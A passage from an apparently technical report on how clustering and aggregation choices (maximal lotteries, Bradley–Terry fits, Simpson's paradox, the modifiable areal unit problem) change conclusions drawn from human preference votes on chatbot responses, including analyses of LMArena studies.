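| Average win rate, cluster weighting | Romance first | Art first |
| Majority wins | Three-way tie | Art first |
| Ranked Pairs | Romance first | Romance first |
| Maximal lottery | Romance 40%, art 20%, food 40% | Romance 40%, art 20%, food 40% in total |

Food ties for the largest share of the lottery despite having the lowest average win rate of the three topics, because it is the only one that beats romance. The shares therefore don't rank topics by popularity. A developer who wants a chatbot to vary its responses could use them directly, but they would confuse an analyst who wants to know which kind of response people like best.

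Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this with their colour preferences, using a training method that approximates a maximal lottery. When the population was evenly divided among three rankings that formed a cycle, the model trained this way gave each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with standard RLHF always gave the same colour (green in that run). In the earlier test with red and blue, the lottery-trained model nearly always answered blue, whether or not green was available. These tests used simulated people and three one-word answers, so they confirm the theory but don't show how well the method works on ordinary responses.

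Protection against exact duplicates doesn't always extend to near-duplicates. Delemazure measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other. With four or more candidates, Ranked Pairs, instant runoff and the Schulze rule can all change their winner when one of two near-clones drops out, however small this share is. In real votes from Scottish local elections, figure skating competitions and small-group deliberations, however, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the winner, especially under rules that are independent of exact clones.

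Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can disturb maximal lotteries too, however similar they are. Suppose people prefer restaurants to food 51% of the time and treat them identically in every other comparison. Restaurants then get the whole 40% share, and food gets nothing. With about 125 comparisons between them, as in the second Paris dataset, which one comes out ahead would be nearly random. An analyst who looked at the clusters separately could conclude that people want to read about restaurants but never about food. Adding the two shares gives 40% whichever one wins, but the analyst must first recognize that the clusters belong together.

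## Aggregating when a cluster contains unlike responses

Merging near-duplicates can protect a ranking, but an analyst who merges too much gets a mixed cluster, whose members annotators value differently. A cluster of jokes, for example, may contain some that readers love and others they don't find funny. All the jokes share one score, which depends on which jokes were in the data and which responses they were compared with.

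### What a mixed cluster's score measures

Let $p(a,b)$ be the chance that response $a$ beats response $b$, and let $q(a,b)$ be the share of the comparisons between clusters A and B that pair $a$ with $b$. The win rate between the clusters is then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} q(a,b)\,p(a,b).$$

Annotators' tastes determine $p$, while the prompts, the models and the rules for pairing responses determine $q$. The win rate can therefore change even if annotators' tastes stay the same.

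Merging a cluster's responses loses nothing if annotators value them all alike when comparing them with any response outside the cluster. For each outside response $b$, $p(a,b)$ is then the same for every $a$ in the cluster, so it doesn't matter which members appeared in the comparisons. Similarly, Wong (2004) notes in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* that merging neighbouring areas with identical values on a map produces a larger area with that value.

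The condition has to hold against *every* outsider, as an invented example shows. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model describes individual responses perfectly. Half of the jokes score 2 and half score −2. Plain answers all score 0, answers with a worked example all score 2, and vague answers all score −2.

| Opponent | Jokes win | Plain answers win |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 50% | 50% |
| Answers with a worked example | 26% | 12% |
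| Vague answers | 74% | 88% |

Jokes and plain answers beat each other equally often. Jokes do better than plain answers against the strong opponent, because the good jokes can win, and worse against the weak opponent, because the bad jokes often lose. No single score for jokes can reproduce all three win rates, although each individual joke has a score that fits its own win rates.

### What the fit recovers when no score is right

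An analyst who fits the Bradley–Terry model to these clusters will still get a score for jokes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what such a score represents. For clusters, their result means that the average log loss equals

$$L(r) = C + \sum_{\{A,B\}} m_{AB}\left[p\log\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}\right].$$

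Here $C$ doesn't depend on the scores, $m_{AB}$ is the share of comparisons between A and B, $p$ is the true win rate between them, and $\hat p$ is the rate the scores predict. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the prediction is right and grows as the prediction gets worse. The fit therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to people's choices, giving more weight to pairs of clusters that are compared more often.

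The ranking of two kinds of response can depend on which other responses they are compared with. If the data contain only jokes, plain answers and answers with a worked example, and all three pairings are equally common, the fit puts jokes 0.21 above plain answers. It predicts that jokes beat plain answers 55% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. If vague answers replace the answers with a worked example, the fit puts plain answers 0.21 above jokes.

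More votes don't solve this problem. Pukdee and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial comparisons from two populations that had the same best-fitting scores, but only one followed the Bradley–Terry model. With 128 comparisons, the predicted win rates were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points for the population that followed the model and 10.2 points for the other. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors fell to 2.8 and 6.6 points. The learned scores came close to the best-fitting ones in both cases, but for the second population even the best-fitting scores gave poor predictions. The simulation used only 16 items, so the size of the errors is weak evidence about real datasets.

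Combining prompts can also create a poor fit where there was none. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently of each other. This independence can hold for every prompt and still fail in the combined data, because winners on coding prompts are always paired with losers on coding prompts. Their version of the model lets a response's score depend on the prompt, but a cluster usually gets one score for all prompts.

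### When the mix of prompts changes

Suppose lists beat prose 70% of the time on coding prompts and 40% of the time on requests for advice. If 80% of the comparisons between lists and prose come from coding prompts, the pooled win rate for lists is

$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 64\%.$$

Suppose people prefer lists to prose in 70% of comparisons on coding prompts and 40% of comparisons on other prompts. If only 20% of the comparisons come from coding prompts, the pooled preference for lists is 46%, and an analyst would conclude that people prefer prose. An analyst whose dataset has more than a third of its comparisons from coding prompts would conclude that people prefer lists, although people have the same tastes in both datasets.

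To find the problem here, the analyst has to calculate the win rate separately for each kind of prompt. Comparing predicted win rates with observed ones wouldn't reveal it, because with only two clusters the Bradley–Terry model can match any pooled rate exactly, whether it is 64% or 46%.

The overall win rate for lists weights each topic by its number of list-versus-prose comparisons, not its number of prompts, because comparisons between two lists or two pieces of prose drop out. Suppose 800 of 1,000 prompts are about coding and 200 ask for advice, with one comparison per prompt. The models nearly always answer coding prompts with lists, so only 80 of the coding comparisons pair a list with prose, while 100 of the advice comparisons do. Lists win 56 of the 80 on coding and 40 of the 100 on advice, or 53% overall. Coding makes up 80% of the prompts but only 44% of the usable comparisons.

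An analyst who wants a figure for all 1,000 prompts can weight each of the two rates by its number of prompts, which gives 64% again. This assumes that the 80 usable coding prompts are typical of the 800. They may not be, since a coding question that leads one model to write prose and the other a list may be unusual.

### Simpson's paradox

A difference in the mix of prompts can even hide a preference that holds for every kind of prompt. Suppose the same dataset also compares tables with prose, and tables do better than lists on both coding and advice prompts. If models mostly used lists for coding and tables for advice, the pooled results may not show that tables do better.

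| | Win rate against prose, coding | Win rate against prose, advice | Share of comparisons from coding | Pooled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 70% | 40% | 80% | 64% |
| Tables | 75% | 45% | 20% | 51% |

Lists have the higher pooled rate because most of their comparisons came from the prompts where any structured format does well. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. Bradley–Terry scores for lists, tables and prose don't correct it, because they can adjust for differences in opponents' strength, but here lists and tables were both compared with the same cluster, prose.

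Splitting the prompts can't reverse the result of a direct comparison between two clusters in this way. If lists beat prose on every kind of prompt, their pooled win rate is an average of numbers above 50%, so it must also be above 50%. Direct comparisons can mislead only if the hidden property differs between the two responses, as length often does.

### A reversal caused by length

Suppose an analyst has 100 comparisons between formal and casual answers. Formal answers win 60% of the time when the two are equally long, but only 30% when the formal answer is short and the casual one is long.

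| Pairing | Comparisons | Formal wins |
|---|---|---|
| Short formal against short casual | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Long formal against long casual | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Short formal against long casual | 60 | 18 (30%) |

Formal answers win 42 of the 100 comparisons, so an analyst who clusters by tone alone would conclude that people prefer casual answers. An analyst who clusters by tone and length gets Bradley–Terry scores of 0 for short casual answers, 0.41 for short formal, 1.25 for long casual and 1.66 for long formal. Formal answers score higher at each length, so this analyst would conclude that people prefer a formal tone, and that casual answers won more often because they were longer.

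Raw win rates for the same four clusters would again suggest the wrong conclusion about tone at equal length. Short formal answers won 30 of 80 comparisons (37.5%), while short casual answers won 8 of 20 (40%). Long formal answers won 60% and long casual answers 62.5%. Casual answers look better at both lengths because most short formal answers faced long casual ones, which are strong opponents. Finer clusters help here only if the analyst also adjusts for differences in opponents.

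The evidence for the effect of length is weaker than the scores suggest. They imply that a long answer beats a short one in the same tone about 78% of the time, but no annotator made that comparison. Because the three pairings link the four clusters in a chain, the model would fit any results exactly (unless one side won every comparison in a pairing), so the analyst can't check its assumptions. The 60% win rate at equal length comes directly from annotators' choices, but it is only 1.3 standard errors above 50%, and a real analysis would need many more than the 40 comparisons used here.

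### Choosing what to hold constant

Either conclusion can be right, depending on the question. A developer who plans to change a chatbot's tone but not the length of its answers needs the comparison at equal length, which favours formal answers. Someone choosing between two existing chatbots, one formal and brief and the other casual and wordy, should use the 30% rate for that pairing. The pooled 42% is the right figure only for someone interested in this particular mix of 100 comparisons.

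The harder case is a developer who will ask for a casual tone without specifying a length. If the casual answers were long only because one company's model is both casual and wordy, length is a confounder, a separate cause of the result that happens to accompany tone, and the analyst should hold it constant. But casual answers may be longer because a casual tone adds friendly openings, reassurance and everyday examples. Length is then part of how the tone affects readers, and an analyst who held it constant would be comparing formal answers with casual ones that lack some of what people like about them.

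An analyst can't distinguish these cases using the votes alone. They need to either know how the responses were produced or collect new comparisons in which a model writes each answer in both tones, sometimes with a fixed length and sometimes without.

Splitting the clusters further may not bring the analyst closer to the truth. Suppose that in 30 of the 40 comparisons at equal length, the formal answer was also more accurate, and it won 21 of them. In the other 10, both answers were equally accurate, and the formal one won only 3. The conclusion reverses again, and people seem to prefer a casual tone when length and accuracy are equal. Whether this conclusion is better depends on why the formal answers were more accurate. If asking for a formal tone makes a model more careful, accuracy is one of the benefits of formality. The new conclusion is also based on only 10 votes.

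The extreme case is to hold readers' own reactions constant by clustering responses by how helpful readers found them. Formal and casual answers within each cluster will then probably win about equally often. Tone could still matter, because it may be one reason readers found an answer helpful.

### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers have studied a similar problem since 1934, when Gehlke and Biehl found that correlations in census data changed as they merged areas. District boundaries are often artificial, and redrawing them can change the results even when the data come from the same people. Wong credits Openshaw and Taylor with naming this the modifiable areal unit problem in 1979.

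In *A Million or so Correlation Coefficients* (1979), Openshaw and Taylor correlated the percentage of votes for the Republican candidate in the 1968 presidential election with the percentage of residents over 65 in Iowa's 99 counties. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, −1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and 0 means no linear relationship. Across the counties, the correlation was 0.35. They then grouped the counties into six regions in several ways.

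| Grouping into six regions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Congressional districts | 0.27 |
| Districts proposed by Republicans | 0.48 |
| Districts proposed by Democrats | 0.63 |
| Functional regions | 0.71 |
| Urban and rural types | 0.86 |

Someone might reasonably use any of these five groupings. Openshaw and Taylor also looked for the most extreme results possible. For many numbers of regions, the correlations ranged from −0.999 to 0.999, although with 72 regions they ranged from −0.579 to 0.927. Openshaw developed a search method to find such extremes, which Openshaw and Rao describe in *Re-engineering 1991 census geography*. The method starts with random regions and moves areas across the borders one at a time, keeping each move that leaves the result no further from the target than before.

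Random groupings usually produce less extreme results. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* reports a test on the Iowa map with artificial data designed to have the same initial correlation and similar geographical patterns. Over 1,000 random groupings into 45 regions, the correlation between one of the most variable pairs of variables tested ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. With 10 regions, it ranged from −0.76 to 0.90, but the average was 0.22 and the standard deviation 0.26, so about two-thirds of the results lay between −0.04 and 0.48. An analyst who picks one sensible clustering is therefore unlikely to get an extreme result by accident, though trying hundreds and keeping the most striking result is closer to Openshaw and Taylor's search.

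Results for groups may also not apply to their members, and assuming that they do is known as the ecological fallacy. The same work cites a 1950 study by Robinson, which correlated being Black with being illiterate in the United States. The correlation was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for the large census divisions. Similarly, an analyst who finds that clusters with longer answers tend to rank higher can't conclude that lengthening an answer would make people like it more.

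### Scale and zoning in clusters of responses

Geographers separate two causes of these changes. The scale effect comes from changing the number of areas, for example by merging small districts into larger ones. The zoning effect comes from moving the boundaries while the number of areas stays about the same.

Wong illustrates both with Washington, D.C., where 69% of residents were non-white. The average non-white share was 72% across both the 433 block groups, which are small census areas, and the 188 tracts that contain them. Across the 27 zip code areas, it was 56%. Wong calls this drop a zoning effect, although having far fewer areas presumably contributed. Weighting each area by its population would have given 69% every time, so these averages must count every area equally, just as cluster weighting counts every cluster equally.

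Boundaries can also matter when the number of areas stays the same. Openshaw and Alvanides, in *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data*, mapped unemployment in the Leeds and Bradford area using its 63 official wards. They also drew 63 new zones with about 8,700 economically active people in each. The new zones showed some areas of high unemployment that the wards had averaged out.

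The method used to cluster responses determines whether the analyst sees the effect of changing the scale (the number of clusters), the zoning (where their boundaries fall), or both. Agglomerative clusters are nested, so asking for more of them changes only the scale. Rerunning k-means with the same k but different starting centres or embeddings changes only the zoning, while rerunning it with a different k changes both.

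The tone and length example shows how much zoning can matter. Its four kinds of answer can form two clusters of two kinds each in three ways:

| The two clusters | Usable comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formal; casual | 100 | Casual wins 58% |
| Long; short | 60 | Long wins 70% |
| Long formal and short casual; short formal and long casual | 40 | Each wins 50% |

Every row has the same votes and the same number of clusters, but the cluster boundaries determine which comparisons count and what they appear to show. No analyst would deliberately choose the last grouping, but an algorithm working from embeddings could produce clusters that are just as hard to interpret.

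Openshaw and Rao argue that the number of areas needs to be only roughly right and that their boundaries generally matter more, because there are far more ways to draw them. Responses can be grouped even more freely, since members of a cluster don't have to be neighbours on a map. Twenty responses can form three clusters in about 580 million ways, but most of these would be nonsense, so the count doesn't show how much the sensible ones differ.

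A small change to a cluster's definition can change the conclusion. Suppose an analyst counts any answer with a bullet point as a list, and lists win 100 of 200 comparisons with prose. In 40 of these, the list has only one or two bullets, and it wins 8. If the analyst instead requires at least three bullets, those 40 comparisons become prose against prose and drop out. Lists now win 92 of 160, or 57.5%. Both definitions are reasonable, so an analyst who sees the votes before choosing one can choose the one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

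Openshaw and Rao note that an analyst can often construct zones that make a model fit with values chosen in advance. This is trivial with single-use responses, because an analyst could put every winning response in one cluster and every losing response in another, and the first cluster would win 100% of the time.

Researchers reach different conclusions about how well these effects can be understood. *The modifiable areal unit problem in political science* concludes from earlier studies that no one can predict how redrawing a map will change the relationship between two variables. Holt, Steel and Tranmer, in *Area homogeneity and the Modifiable Areal Unit Problem*, argue that the problem arises because analysts leave the effects of areas out of their statistical models, and that including them explains why results change. Both can be right, since an analyst may be able to explain a change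 afterwards without having been able to predict it.

In the tone and length example, the equivalent remedy is to give the model one number for a formal tone and another for a long answer. The fitted values are 0.41 for tone and 1.25 for length, which match the scores for the four clusters. The fit also provides a check that those scores didn't, because it assumes that tone matters equally at both lengths. The data support this assumption, since formal answers win 60% of the time among both short and long answers. The analyst still has to decide whether to include length in the model, which depends on whether the question is about tone alone or about tone and everything that comes with it.

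## What changes when public preference data are clustered differently

Most studies that regroup public preference data cluster prompts and compare the models that answered them, so their findings apply to response clustering only by analogy. Regrouping prompts changes which votes count towards each category but leaves the same models to rank, whereas regrouping responses changes the items themselves and which comparisons are usable. Prompt studies can therefore show how rankings change with the mix of prompts or with small samples, but not what happens when an analyst splits near-duplicate responses or merges unlike ones.

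A short literature search found no study that clusters the responses in a public preference dataset at several granularities and compares the conclusions. *TaP* clusters responses, but only to choose which ones to compare. It normally picks the response nearest each cluster's centre, but it always uses GPT-4's response to represent the cluster that contains it. A win for that cluster might therefore reflect GPT-4's quality more than the cluster's.

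### Grouping the reasons for people's choices

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) comes closest to a study of response clusters, but it groups explanations of why one response won. The researchers took the early Arena release of 33,000 conversations and kept 18,319 English, single-turn comparisons with a clear winner. For each comparison, they gave GPT-4o both responses and the user's choice and had it list likely reasons for that choice. GPT-4o then merged the 4,469 distinct reasons into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of comparisons.

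GPT-4o cited clarity in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and conciseness in 15% (most had two reasons). These percentages depend on how GPT-4o merged the reasons. For example, it put "simplicity of language" under conciseness, though it would have fit equally well under clarity. The percentages also leave out how often thorough answers lost, because GPT-4o explained only why the winner won. An analyst therefore can't safely conclude from them that people want thorough answers much more often than short ones.

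The researchers report that the 21 categories represent more than 89% of the 4,469 reasons. However, the category counts they list add up to 2,752, or 62%, so the 89% is presumably a share of comparisons. If so, the last step dropped over a third of the distinct reasons.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also ranked models using only the comparisons labelled with a given reason. GPT-4 came first overall but third for conciseness, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca 13B, based on about 2,800 comparisons. Alpaca 13B came first for "concentration", which includes staying focused, but only about 300 comparisons had that label. The researchers give no margins of error for any of the rankings. They didn't repeat the rankings with all 230 categories. Each of the 209 they dropped applied to fewer than 184 comparisons, so ranking models within one of them would have produced mostly noise.

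### Choosing 400 clusters of prompts

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) grouped prompts from the LMArena 140K release into different numbers of clusters. Their data contain 135,634 judgements of 53 models, collected from April to July 2025. GPT-5 mini first summarized each prompt's topic and purpose in 12 to 20 English words, so that prompts with the same purpose would be grouped together even if their wording differed. The researchers then embedded the summaries and ran k-means with 100 to 600 clusters, in steps of 100.

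With 400 or more clusters, the clusters were more specific, containing significantly more distinct terms than at lower numbers. But each cluster also had fewer votes. With 400 clusters, each model appears only about 13 times in a cluster of average size. The probability that two models' score distributions overlapped rose almost linearly with the number of clusters, so overlap alone gives no reason to prefer 400 to 300 or 500. Jung and colleagues chose 400 as a middle ground, which depends on how specific they wanted the clusters to be and how much overlap they would accept.

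Most of the results use broader categories than the 400 clusters. GPT-5.2 proposed a way to group the clusters, but its categories weren't consistently coherent, so the researchers moved 13% of the clusters and added 10% of the higher-level categories by hand. They ended up with 53 middle-level categories inside 8 broad ones.

To check robustness, they repeated the procedure twice for each of the six values of k. Each time, they identified the 20% of middle-level categories whose model rankings differed most from the overall ranking and the 20% whose rankings differed least. They then checked whether the same prompts fell into the same group. Of the prompts compared, 86% stayed in the same group and the rest switched to the other. Cohen's kappa was 0.71, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

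This check shows that certain prompts tend to produce unusual rankings, but it doesn't test whether the same models rank highest each time. Claude could lead an unusual category in one run and Gemini in another, and the agreement would still be high. The check also excludes the middle 60% of categories, and all the runs used the same embedding and clustering method.

### Where the rankings of models change

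For each of the 53 middle-level categories, Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate and measured the rank correlation with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was lowest for data processing and analysis (0.60), web frontends (0.70), and simple factual queries (0.76).

None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The overall list could badly mislead a developer choosing a model to clean up spreadsheets. This difference would probably have been smaller with only the 8 broad categories, because data processing would then share a category with questions about choosing language models and computer vision.

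Some of the spread in correlations must come from chance. In a middle-level category of average size, each model has about 70 votes with a clear winner, too few to rank closely matched models reliably. The researchers smoothed the win rates to allow for small samples, but this can also affect the correlations. If smoothing moves each model's win rate in a category towards its overall win rate, rankings in small categories will resemble the overall ranking simply because the categories are small.

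Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2025) warn in *Arena Explorer* against comparing different models' win rates, because each model faces a different set of opponents. Jung and colleagues rank models by win rate, so a model could also gain or lose a few places in one category because its opponents there were easier or harder to beat.

Chance is less likely to have lifted three Claude models at once. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found in the same LMArena release that related models tend to do better or worse than expected on the same topics. Compared with unrelated models, the correlation was 0.34 higher for versions of one model, 0.12 higher for different sizes of one generation, and 0.15 higher for other models from the same lab.

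Differences between categories are harder to find among the best models. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) used the LMArena 140K data for five leading models and found that none consistently beat another within a category. It concluded that broad task categories alone are not informative enough to distinguish top models. But this analysis had only 3,325 comparisons, about 330 per pair of models before dividing by category, so it could easily have missed a real advantage of a few percentage points.

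### One model's lead in mathematics

The clearest change in Jung and colleagues' results is for minimax-m1, which ranks 19th overall but first in mathematics. This ranking uses a mathematics label supplied with the dataset rather than the 400 clusters. Minimax-m1 also did well in the clusters' mathematics category, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30 (82%), more than eight standard errors above its win rate elsewhere. The two groupings presumably share many votes, but the result doesn't depend on one algorithm's cluster boundaries.

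In two of the 400 fine clusters, the model won 95% of its comparisons on algebra problems and 92% on advanced number theory. Jung and colleagues take this as evidence that it is good at difficult calculations rather than routine ones. They report that these rates are 5.43 and 4.16 standard errors above its win rate elsewhere. If that rate is about 50%, the number theory result comes from roughly 25 votes, perhaps 23 wins and 2 losses. The model won about 80% of its other mathematics comparisons, and its number theory win rate is only about 1.4 standard errors above that.

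There are also 21,200 combinations of 53 models and 400 clusters, so chance alone would produce at least one result as extreme as 4.16 about half the time. The number theory result is believable mainly because the model does well in mathematics as a whole, so the finer cluster adds little.

Finer categories can still reveal weaknesses. Jung and colleagues built an interface for exploring their categories and asked ten people with experience of AI models to use it to choose a model. One participant, choosing a model for mathematics education, noticed that the MiniMax model did poorly at comparing decimal numbers, but gave this little weight because students could probably do that themselves. Another dismissed a Kimi model's 100% win rate in a mathematics education category because the sample was small. A third combined related categories to get enough votes. A fourth thought a broad category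 was relevant until they saw that its subcategories included unrelated tasks. The participants were in effect choosing a different granularity for each decision, which they couldn't do with a single published ranking.

### Sorting responses by correctness or viewpoint

Two smaller analyses by Jung and colleagues do sort responses. Two language models agreed on whether each response was correct for 2,143 mathematics problems with a definite answer. Exactly one response was correct in 23% of cases, and people chose it 74% of the time. Both were correct in 67%, and people still preferred one in 56% of those.

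Suppose an analyst used these labels as two clusters, correct and incorrect. About 490 comparisons would be between clusters, and the analyst would conclude that people prefer correct answers. But the analysis would leave out about 800 comparisons in which people chose between two correct answers. Finer clusters might show what people preferred in those comparisons.

The researchers looked for an explanation in style. GPT-5.2 tagged each response for six traits, and the most common among winning responses were conciseness (50%), elaboration (48%) and rich structure (39%). These figures don't show that people like any of the three, because a trait could be just as common among losing responses.

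The other analysis concerns political and historical disputes. Three language models labelled the 2,316 responses to 1,158 prompts, and by majority vote 139 responses took a particular position instead of presenting several viewpoints. Only 81 comparisons had a clear winner and one response of each kind, so about 93% of the comparisons couldn't be used. The responses that took a position won 54% of the 81, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 65%. This result is consistent with anything from a slight preference for balanced responses to a strong preference for ones that take a position.

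Splitting the result by subject would not help because there are too few cases. The researchers sorted the prompts into six types and listed 41 cases of position-taking on questions about China, 19 on value judgements such as which country is right in a conflict, and 3 on human rights. Even if all 41 cases about China had produced a usable vote, their win rate would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

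### Repeated prompts

Stanford AIMS Lab notes that prompts in the 140K release rarely recur, but Jung and colleagues found one exception. Users asked 205 times, with only small changes of wording, how many r's are in "strawberry", which is a popular test because some language models get it wrong.

These prompts make up 0.15% of the data, so they can hardly affect an overall win rate. They have more influence on a category when it is small. With 100 clusters, they would be about 15% of an average-sized cluster, and with 400 they could make up most of one. A model that miscounts the letters would lose some ground if the prompts were grouped with other word puzzles, but could come last if they had their own category. If the analyst then weighted every cluster equally, this one question would count as much as an entire field of programming.

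The researchers also found over 1,000 simple greetings, such as "hi there". The two responses to a greeting were often nearly the same, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with about 73% in the dataset as a whole. Jung and colleagues suggest that many of these choices were arbitrary. If so, a cluster of greetings would contain many votes but very little information about response quality.

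Removing repeated prompts is an easy check. When Bakshi and colleagues did so in a larger Arena dataset, their main estimates barely changed.

### Changing the embedding model

After removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues clustered about 52,000 English prompts from June to August 2024. They used a BERTopic pipeline similar to Chiang and colleagues', with a minimum cluster size of 20, and then assigned the outliers to clusters. GPT-4o named and described each of these narrow categories, and the researchers clustered the descriptions to form broad categories.

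The order of models changed even between broad categories. Claude did better than Gemini in technology and programming but worse in creative writing. Narrower categories showed further variation. Within programming, GPT-4o had a lower win rate on questions about the performance of processors and graphics chips, and within creative writing, Gemini did especially well on parodies of the video game *Genshin Impact*. Results on these parodies would be an odd basis for choosing a model to write short stories, and are probably an odd thing to include in an average for creative writing.

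Tang and colleagues compared two embedding models on a sample of 10,000 prompts. With all-mpnet-base-v2, questions about AI became part of a very large programming category. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, they formed their own category, and the broad categories were more even in size. The researchers say choosing between these results depends on human preference.

They don't report how the models ranked under the second set of categories. The change of embedding hardly matters if the same models do best on AI questions and on programming. If different models do best, changing the embedding model could change the reported leader in "programming", even with the same prompts and votes. Jung and colleagues' robustness check couldn't have detected this, since it kept the embedding model fixed.

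### Topics without margins of error

It is unclear which data Bhandarkar and colleagues used for their 29 topics of whole conversations. They name LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from April to August 2023, and describe it as containing pairs of responses with votes. But *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) lists one model for each conversation and no vote. One of the most common models in Bhandarkar and colleagues' results is also gpt-4-1106-preview, whose name refers to November 2023, after the collection period ended. They may instead have used over 55,000 conversations with votes that LMSYS (2024), the group that created Chatbot Arena, released for a prediction contest.

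BERTopic classified about 24,000 conversations as outliers, and the researchers excluded them from the topic analysis. That is over 40% of the conversations if they used the contest data. They don't report whether the overall model ranking was the same with and without the outliers.

The order at the top of a ranking can be extremely fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes an Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, which also includes gpt-4-1106-preview, where removing two specially chosen votes changes the leader. Removing two at random would almost never do this. After all comparisons with the second-placed model were excluded, changing the leader required removing 38 votes, so much of the fragility came from two nearly equal models. Excluding 24,000 outliers could easily reorder models that close.

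Bhandarkar and colleagues report "normalized" win rates in the largest topics for the five models with the most wins. For example, gpt-4-0314 scores 49.97% on social issues, and gpt-4-1106-preview leads on gaming with 21.53%. The paper gives no formula for the normalization, but 21.53% is probably not an ordinary win rate, because the leading model would then have won only about a fifth of its comparisons. Readers can't tell whether the gaming figures reflect how well these models do on gaming or how common the topic is.

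The paper defines another measure, total wins divided by total appearances, on which the older gpt-3.5-turbo-0314 ranks first with 68.59%. This measure doesn't adjust for opponents' strength, and a model that appeared mainly in the Arena's early months might have faced weaker opponents.

Bhandarkar and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests for any topic-level result. They set a high minimum cluster size to get broad topics, and they built a tree showing which topics were most similar. They could easily have used the tree to check the leaders of the smallest topics, for example by merging HTML forms with web development and seeing whether llama2-70b-steerlm-chat was still among the leaders. If its lead came from a handful of votes, it would probably have disappeared.

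The researchers found that the shorter response won 57.9% of the time, and with tens of thousands of votes, chance can't explain a gap that large. But they calculated this figure for the whole dataset before clustering, so it could combine a strong preference for short answers on some topics with a preference for long ones on others.

### When finer topics don't remove an effect

Bakshi and colleagues studied whether votes between related models are more decisive than Bradley–Terry scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 comparisons between them that had a clear winner, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%. The researchers then used topic clusters to test an explanation for what they had found.

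The researchers measured this by replacing $r_a-r_b$ in the Bradley–Terry formula with $k(r_a-r_b)$, where they set the multiplier $k$ to 1 for unrelated models. A value above 1 for related models means the stronger one wins more often than the scores alone would predict. In 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, $k$ was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab.

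Mixing topics could produce this pattern. Suppose one of two unrelated models is much better at coding and the other at writing. Pooling the votes partly cancels these differences, so the models look evenly matched. Related models tend to be good at the same things, so less of the difference between them cancels. If this were the whole explanation, giving each model a separate score for each topic should bring the multipliers close to 1.

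To test this, Bakshi and colleagues represented each prompt by its distinctive words and grouped the prompts into 20 topics with k-means. They replaced the score $r_a$ with $r_a + u_{a,c}$, where $u_{a,c}$ adjusts model $a$'s score for topic $c$, and penalized large adjustments. Only two smaller Arena releases include the prompts, so the single-score multipliers in the table differ from those above.

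| Release | Relationship | One score per model | Scores for 20 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140K (2025) | Versions | 1.24 | 1.46 |
| | Sizes | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| | Same lab | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| 100K (2024) | Versions | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| | Sizes | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| | Same lab | 1.19 | 1.23 |

The multipliers rose with 20 topics and were larger still with 50, so an analyst would have reached the same conclusion with no topics, 20 or 50. The multipliers' exact sizes are much less certain because the 140K release has only nine pairs of versions. The 95% interval for sizes with 20 topics runs from 1.02 to 1.52.

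The researchers caution that prompts still vary within each topic, so mixing prompts could still contribute to the result. Their topics also varied greatly in size. The largest in the 140K release held 37,478 votes, nearly 40% of those with a clear winner, and must have covered many different tasks. The 50-topic result is somewhat reassuring, but that grouping is still coarse compared with Jung and colleagues' 400.

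Bakshi and colleagues also ran an experiment at the level of single prompts, with language models as judges. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four judges made 138,400 judgements, each time choosing the best of two or three anonymous answers. The researchers tested whether a near-copy of one answer takes votes mainly from that answer, as the two floors of the Chinese restaurant took votes from each other in the earlier example. They measured how much the odds of an unrelated answer beating the original rose when the third option was a near-copy of the original rather than another unrelated answer of similar strength.

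With all prompts pooled, the log-odds rose by 0.10 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), or about an 11% rise in the odds. Within individual prompts, the average rise was only 0.03, and the interval of −0.03 to 0.09 includes zero, though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. This is a different effect from the one in the table, but here granularity did matter. Part of the apparent competition between similar answers may have come from pooling prompts on which both related models did well with prompts on which both did badly.

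## Describing responses by features instead of clusters

A response can be a refusal, an apology and a bulleted list at once, but it can belong to only one cluster, so an analyst who clusters has to decide which of the three matters. The analyst can instead record all three as features and estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

### Several attributes at once

As in the simplest reward models, the analyst describes each response $a$ by a row of numbers $x_a$ and predicts the choice from the differences between the two rows:

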